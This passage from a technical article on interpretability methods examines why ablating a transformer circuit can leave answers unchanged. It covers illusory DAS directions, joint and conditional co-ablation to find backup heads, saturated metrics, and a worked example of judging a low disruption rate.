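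The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the first two units. If x = 1, deleting v changes the hidden units to (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output becomes 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0. The answer disappears even though the unit that carries it is unchanged, because the deletion turns variation in the disconnected unit into activity in the dormant one, which cancels the signal. Exchanging v between inputs is just as misleading. Inserting its value for x = 5 gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5, which wrongly suggests that the network stores its input along v.

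Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on IOI. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping the activations' components along it between two prompts changes the answer as desired. The prompts differed only in the order of the first two names. They trained one direction in the MLP block of layer 8, which earlier research had found to matter little for the task, and another in the residual stream after that layer, both at the last token.

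| What they exchanged | Fall in logit difference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name movers' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect came from a part disconnected from the block's output, as in the small network. Such parts are easy to find because the block reduces 3,072 units to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones, which makes it unlikely that the direction reflects anything the model learned. They recommend intervening on the residual stream, since information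 from earlier components can't bypass it at that position.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that the next step ignores, so a faithful direction may also have a disconnected part. In the small network, the third unit's direction carries the signal, but removing its disconnected part leaves only 20% of its effect, so this test would classify even the correct direction as an illusion.

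The 20% figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. If the researcher rescales it to length 1, as in an ordinary exchange along a direction, it regains its full effect. The remaining part of the misleading direction does too, because the network has only one output and both remainders point the same way. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't distinguish the two directions in this example, but it may still be informative in GPT-2, where the MLP block has 768 outputs.

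Wu and colleagues' other main objection is that only 4.2% of answers flipped. GPT-2 small gets more than 90% of the prompts right, so they see this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so moving the logit difference by almost half is important even if few answers change. Both points are fair. The MLP result is good evidence that an intervention can change the logit difference through a route the model doesn't use, but it doesn't show such an intervention flipping many answers.

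Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest comparing a direction's effect with the effect of exchanging the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training. They examined 4,630 combinations of layer and position in six small models where exchanging the whole activation had no reliable positive effect on the answer. A DAS direction had a reliable positive effect at 4,300 of them, though usually a small one. Most of this excess effect disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of exchanging the whole activation rather than to change the answer as much as possible.

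This comparison isn't decisive. It would flag the MLP direction in GPT-2, but also the residual stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues had validated in other ways. It would miss the misleading direction in the small network, whose effect exactly equals that of the whole hidden layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested exchanges rather than deletions, so their figures don't show how often the same fault inflates a disruption rate. The risk is probably greatest when researchers train a direction to break a behaviour and then cite the broken behaviour as proof that the model needed it.

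## Testing whether another part of the model does the same job

An ablation can pass all these checks and still leave most answers unchanged. Either the answers never depended on the circuit, or another part of the model produces them when the circuit is ablated. To support the second explanation, a researcher has to find that other part and show that the behaviour fails when both are ablated. Testing a guess about which components could be substitutes takes the least work, and searching for them takes more.

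### Ablating suspected substitutes together

Joint ablation requires running each prompt four times: with the model intact, with the circuit ablated, with the suspected substitute ablated, and with both ablated. If the two are substitutes, like the branches of an OR gate, ablating both should lower the margin by much more than the sum of the drops from ablating each alone.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ran such a test on IOI in Pythia 1B, which ranks the right name first on 90.4% of the prompts. Xu chose two groups of late heads by where they attend at the end of the sentence, and replaced their outputs with averages:

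| Heads ablated | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Five that attend mainly to the right name, like name movers | +7 points |
| Five that attend mainly to the repeated name, like S-inhibition heads | −33 points |
| Both groups | −53 points |

If the effects added up, the joint ablation would cause a 26-point drop. The actual drop was twice that, and the average logit difference changed sign, from 4.00 to −0.47. Judging by the result of ablating them alone, the name-mover-like heads seem slightly harmful, but they matter once the other group is ablated.

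Xu also describes a separate early route through heads in layers 1 to 7 that attend to the previous token. But ablating those heads reduced performance by 82 points while the late heads were intact, which shouldn't happen if either route could do the task alone. The late heads more likely depend on the early ones. GPT-2 small also preferred the right name on only 57% of Xu's prompts, compared with 99.3% of those in the original IOI study by Wang and colleagues, and this difference is unexplained.

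The control for a joint ablation should keep the circuit ablated and, in place of the suspected substitute, ablate random sets of components of the same size and kind. Otherwise, a large joint effect may only mean that the model works badly without so many components. Random sets are less useful as controls in the earliest layers. On a task that continues sequences such as the days of the week, ablating five selected heads in OLMo 1B lowered performance by 81 points, but ablating the random heads Xu drew from the same layers lowered it by 57.5 points on average.

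When the ablated set is very large, there may be no suitable control set. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablates a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B, which removes 97.1% of the model's improvement on repeated text. Ablating a random set of the same size from the remaining heads removes 2.9%. But a control that also matches the group's layers has to share 222 heads with it, and ablating that control removes 90.5%. In GPT-Neo, ablating random sets matched only for size removes 63.5%, so a large joint effect in that model is weak evidence about particular heads.

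### When a joint effect indicates a backup

Papers differ on whether two components count as redundant when ablating both has a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, or a larger one. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), measures how far ablating attention heads changes the model's output distribution. Ablating one pair together produced a change of 0.004, while the separate changes summed to 0.019, and the paper calls such heads "mutually substitutable backup heads". *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which studies a classifier for particle physics, also labels a pair redundant because its joint effect (0.73) is smaller than the sum of the separate effects (2.24).

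As with Geneformer, these results are the opposite of what substitutes would produce. In both pairs, the joint effect is less than half the sum of the separate effects, so ablating at least one of the heads alone did more damage than ablating both, and removing the other head partly undid that damage. Components in series can also produce a joint effect below the sum. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this smaller joint effect in all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head from the groups that supply it with information.

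A joint effect above the sum of the separate effects is not enough to identify a backup either. In *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), mean-ablating GPT-2 small's name movers lowered the IOI margin by 0.304, and ablating the two heads that work against the right answer raised it by 2.270. If the effects simply added, ablating both groups would have raised the margin by 1.966, but it rose by only 0.136. That is 1.830 lower than predicted, a larger interaction than the one of about 1.1 between the name movers and their backups. The two opposing heads are not backups, though, because ablating them with the name movers already gone still raised the margin by 0.440, which means they were still pushing towards the wrong name, only less strongly.

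A backup has to meet a stricter condition, which is that ablating it must lower the margin more when the circuit is also ablated than when the circuit is intact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked this for individual heads in the IOI circuit, replacing activations with those from sentences with three unrelated names. Ablating head 10.2 lowered the margin by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 with the name movers ablated. But three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had almost the same effect in both conditions, so a head's published label as a backup doesn't show that it passes this test.

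### Saturated measures can imitate an interaction

Researchers have to measure interactions on a scale where independent contributions add up. Probabilities are unsuitable because they flatten out near 0 and 1. Suppose two heads contribute independently to the margin m in a choice between two names, so that the probability of the right name is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ):

| Measure | Intact | Either head removed | Both removed | Joint drop minus sum |
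|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, confident model | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability, confident model | 0.993 | 0.924 | 0.500 | 0.35 |
| Margin, less confident model | 2 | −2 | −6 | 0 |
| Probability, less confident model | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.002 | −0.64 |

The heads are independent in both models, but measuring their effects by probability makes them look like substitutes in the first model and like two steps of a chain in the second.

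Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a general reason for this. For the interaction between a component and the rest of the model, they prove that

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where δ_M and δ_B are the changes that the component and everything bypassing it make to the residual stream. H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the score, which measures how curved the score is. If the score is a straight-line function of the stream, H̄ is zero and so is the interaction. Using the logit difference removes the curvature that comes from converting logits into probabilities or answers. Any interaction that remains comes from later components and normalisation.

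KL divergence, the measure used in the sycophancy study, is also nonlinear. For small changes to the logits, it grows roughly with the square of the change. If ablating each of two heads independently makes the same small change to the logits, ablating both has about twice the sum of their separate effects, which would look like substitution.

The logit difference can also show contributions that accuracy misses. In OLMoE, a model that activates only some of its parameters on each token, ablating the S-inhibition-like heads changed Xu's accuracy figure by less than one point but lowered the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

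Another safeguard is to remove the circuit gradually. *Conditional Co-Ablation* scales down the output of GPT-2 small's name movers and measures how much further the IOI margin falls, on average, when one more head is ablated:

| Name mover output removed | Margin | Further drop, backup head | Further drop, random head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.58 | 0.047 | −0.004 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 0.062 | −0.009 |
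| 50% | 2.44 | 0.076 | −0.014 |
| 75% | 2.40 | 0.090 | −0.019 |
| 100% | 2.36 | 0.104 | −0.023 |

The backup heads' effect grows steadily from the first step, whereas it would stay flat and then jump if the interaction came from a cut-off in the measure. Ahmad and colleagues' account, in which later components always respond in proportion to the signal, also predicts a steady increase.

### Conditional co-ablation

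If there is no obvious suspect, the same paper's main method can search for one. The researcher supplies a primary set S, such as a circuit with a low disruption rate, and treats every other component u as a candidate:

1. Run the intact model and store its logits, z₀.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and calculate the change in the logits, δ(u) = z₀ − z(u).
3. Ablate all of S together and store the logits, z(S).
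4. Keep S ablated, ablate each candidate as well, and calculate the further change, δ(u | S) = z(S) − z(S ∪ {u}).
5. Rank the candidates by how much their effect grew.

The score is

growth(u) = E[size of δ(u | S)] − E[size of δ(u)]

where E averages over prompts. The size of a change v is Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities pᵢ. A change that shifts every logit equally has size zero because it doesn't affect the probabilities.

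Subtracting the intact effect stops components that always matter from dominating the ranking. A head scores zero if ablating it changes the logits in the same way with or without S, however important the head is. The method needs two runs of the prompts per candidate, plus one for the intact model and one for S. With 48 prompts, scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B took six minutes on one GPU.

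A short proof shows why measurements on the intact model may not be enough. Suppose the logits are

z = base + [q + (1 − q)b]w

where q is 1 when S is present and 0 when it is removed, w is the contribution that favours the right answer, and b is the activation of a dormant backup. A second component, n, has no influence on the logits at all. Both activations are 1 in the intact model.

While S is present, b and n are both multiplied by zero, so ablating either one or changing it slightly has no effect. Any score based only on a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect must therefore rate them equally. Once S is gone, b supplies all of w, so ablating b removes w, while ablating n still has no effect.

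The proof doesn't rule out using other clues in the intact model to find backup heads. On IOI, ranking heads by how closely their output size varied with that of the name movers did almost as well as conditional co-ablation. Ranking them by attention to the right name did slightly better, but this requires knowing what the backups should attend to.

### How well the method finds backups

In the main test, S was the three name movers, and the targets were the eight published backup heads among 141 candidates. The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

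| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Growth after removing the name movers | 0.941 |
| Effect after removing the name movers, without subtracting the intact effect | 0.758 |
| Best gradient-based score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Growth after removing other sets of three heads | About 0.40 |

For the last row, the experimenters searched 5,000 random sets of heads and kept the 16 most similar to the name movers in damage to the margin, overall change in output and depth. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, so the method's result depends on which heads are missing rather than on general damage.

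Despite the AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight backups ranked in the top eight, and about six in the top 20. The choice of targets also favours the method, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups from their effects after removing the name movers. To address this, the experimenters defined five dormant heads using only the intact model's attention patterns, copying behaviour and direct effects on the output. The AUC for these was 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation, though three of the five were among the original eight.

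The experimenters also tested whether adding the selected heads made a circuit more complete. They removed the name movers from the circuit and from the whole model, then measured the gap between the resulting changes in the margin. Adding the eight highest-ranked heads to a circuit without backups reduced this gap from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads gave a gap of 0.50. Adding the top eight heads ranked by effect size after removal, without the subtraction, reduced it further, to 0.18, but only one of those heads was a published backup. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that the added heads are the real backups.

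The evidence beyond IOI is weaker. Across four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, the ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with a direct measure of how much each head repaired the behaviour. In eight other models, the experimenters ablated the induction heads together with the ten highest-ranked candidates. Averaged over model families, this did 6.7 times as much damage as ablating the induction heads together with ten random heads. Choosing the candidates by a gradient-based score from the intact model worked slightly better, doing 6.9 times as much damage.

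The researcher doesn't need to supply right answers or known backups, but does need to choose S well. Supplying just one of the three name movers still gave an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to all three lowered it to 0.74. The score measures only the size of an effect, so a head that has become more harmful can rank as highly as one that has become more helpful. The researcher should therefore ablate the top candidates together with S on new prompts and check the margin.

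Conditional co-ablation can also miss backups that can replace each other. If either of two dormant heads could take over from S, ablating one leaves the other to do the job, so both get a score of zero.

### Searching again after removing the circuit

A broader test is to remove the circuit and run the original circuit search again on what remains. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* does this for sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which should continue with a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which should continue with a thing. Its score compares the average logit of about 450 nouns for people with that of about as many nouns for things.

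The table gives faithfulness, where 1 is the intact model's preference and 0 is its preference on the corrupted prompt:

| Model | After ablating the top 20 edges | After ablating the most damaging other set of 20 | Best circuit found after removing the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.712 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 | 0.056 |
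| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 | 0.016 |

When the experimenters instead removed the full circuit, which had thousands of edges, no circuit they found in the remainder scored above 0.001.

The first two columns are strong evidence that the top 20 edges are necessary. The second search adds little, because the remaining model had already lost almost all of the behaviour. Searching again is more useful when the disruption rate is low, because the behaviour has survived and some part of the remaining model must be producing it.

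The location of the edges also limits the conclusion. One of the most important edges connects the input to the first MLP block, and cutting edges this early can remove information from several later routes at once, just as ablating A1 and B1 disables both routes in the two-route model. The result is therefore evidence against a route that bypasses these edges, but not against redundancy later in the model.

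Failing to find a backup does not prove that none exists. According to the animacy study, a backup might appear only with a different score, different sentences or a much larger set of edges. A search that scores edges one at a time can also miss an OR gate. Testing every combination isn't feasible, since even GPT-2 small has about 3 trillion possible sets of eight heads outside the name movers.

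### Cumulative removal curves

Ablating one fixed set of heads measures the effect at only one set size. A cumulative removal curve shows how the effect changes as the researcher ablates more of a ranked list. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) ablates the top 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 heads, and so on until none remain, and compares the result with five random orderings. Within each random ordering, every set contains the previous one, so changes along the curve come from the added heads rather than from a new draw. The random sets match the ranked sets in number of heads but not in the layers those heads come from.

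The animacy curves fall almost immediately. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in models that grade text, for example by rating a sentence's grammar from 1 to 5 or answering yes or no. Feldhus and colleagues replaced the circuit's edges with their values from corrupted prompts, one after another in order of importance. Accuracy generally held up to some threshold and then collapsed. It withstood more ablations on the yes-or-no versions than on the rating versions, which they attribute to redundant pathways. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy often fell after they replaced a single edge.

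Redundancy could explain a plateau followed by a collapse, but many small independent contributions would produce the same curve. The difference between formats doesn't show which explanation is correct either, because a small shift can turn a rating of 4 into a 3 but may not turn a yes into a no. The expected rating also collapsed, but it can saturate because it is calculated from probabilities. The margin would be more informative because it distinguishes independent contributions from an OR gate.

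A curve can also reveal opposing effects within the ablated set. *Decodability is Not Causality* reports a flip rate that peaks with 96 features ablated and then falls by two thirds. The margin drops from 2.28 to 0.10 at that point, then recovers to 1.87 with all 126 ablated. The model gave confident answers throughout, and the last features removed pushed the margin in the opposite direction from the earlier ones. A researcher who tested only the full set would have seen a flip rate of 10% and might have looked for a backup that didn't exist.

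### From a 12% disruption rate to a verdict

Suppose a researcher ablates a five-head circuit in a model that chooses between two names. The ablation changes the answers to 24 of 200 held-out prompts that the intact model gets right, a disruption rate of 12% (95% interval 8% to 17%). Ablating any one of 100 matched control sets changes no more than 7% of the answers, so the circuit probably contributes to the answer.

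To check the ablation, the researcher repeats it with a second replacement value and gets a rate of 14%. The researcher also runs a ceiling test, using sentences that favour neither name, to estimate what the rate would be if the information were completely lost, and gets 50%.

Next, the researcher runs conditional co-ablation on separate prompts, selects the five highest-ranked heads, and tests them on the original 200:

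| Intervention | Answers changed | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.6 |
| Ablate the circuit | 12% | 2.5 |
| Ablate the second group | 3% | 3.3 |
| Ablate both | 44% | 0.3 |
| Ablate the circuit and a random group of five (median of 100) | 15% | 2.3 |
| Ablate the circuit and hold the second group at its intact outputs | 38% | 0.6 |

Ablating the two groups separately lowers the margin by 1.1 and 0.3, but ablating them together lowers it by 3.3. None of the random groups raises the disruption rate above 21%, so the effect is specific to the second group. Together, the two groups account for most of the model's ability to choose the right name.

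In the last row, the researcher prevents the second group from responding to the ablation, and the margin falls from 2.5 to 0.6. The group's response therefore added 1.9 to the margin, which indicates self-repair. If the margin had stayed at 2.5, the second group would already have been supplying the information in the intact model, which would indicate ordinary redundancy. The circuit is not strictly necessary for most of these answers, but the rate of 12% greatly understates its contribution in the intact model.

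### Matching results to explanations

If an ablation changes a model's activations but not its performance on a task, another part may be doing the same job, or the ablated part may be irrelevant to the task. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tests the attention heads in Geneformer whose attention best matches known relationships between genes. Disrupting these heads left a score for predicting the effects of genetic changes at about 0.70, and ablating 20 random heads did slightly more damage. The interventions clearly changed the model's internal activations, and ablating the selected heads changed its logits 23 times as much as ablating random ones. The paper describes the result as distributed redundancy, but no joint ablation identified a substitute, so the result fits at least as well with the selected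 heads being irrelevant to this prediction.

| Explanation | Result of ablating the circuit | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Answers and margins change no more than with matched controls | Several sound ablations agree, and ablating the circuit adds nothing when other likely routes are gone |
| Redundant | Few answers change | Ablating a second set as well breaks the behaviour, and holding that set at its intact outputs does not |
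| Self-repairing | Few answers change, and the margin falls by less than the circuit's direct contribution | A second set contributes more after the ablation, and preventing this response breaks the behaviour |
| Failed ablation | Few answers change | A corrected ablation of the same circuit breaks the behaviour without comparable damage from controls |
| Undecided | Few answers change | Replacement values disagree, controls do similar damage, or no second set explains the surviving behaviour |

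These explanations can overlap. For example, a model may have two active routes and also repair part of the damage when it loses one.

A report on a low disruption rate should include:

- the disruption rate and average margin after ablating the circuit, the suspected substitute and both, with intervals
- the same figures for matched controls, including the circuit combined with random sets
- the replacement values, and the effect of replacing everything
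- how the researcher chose the suspected substitute, and on which prompts
- whether the substitute's contribution changed after the circuit was ablated
- any searches that found nothing, including the method and the largest set tested
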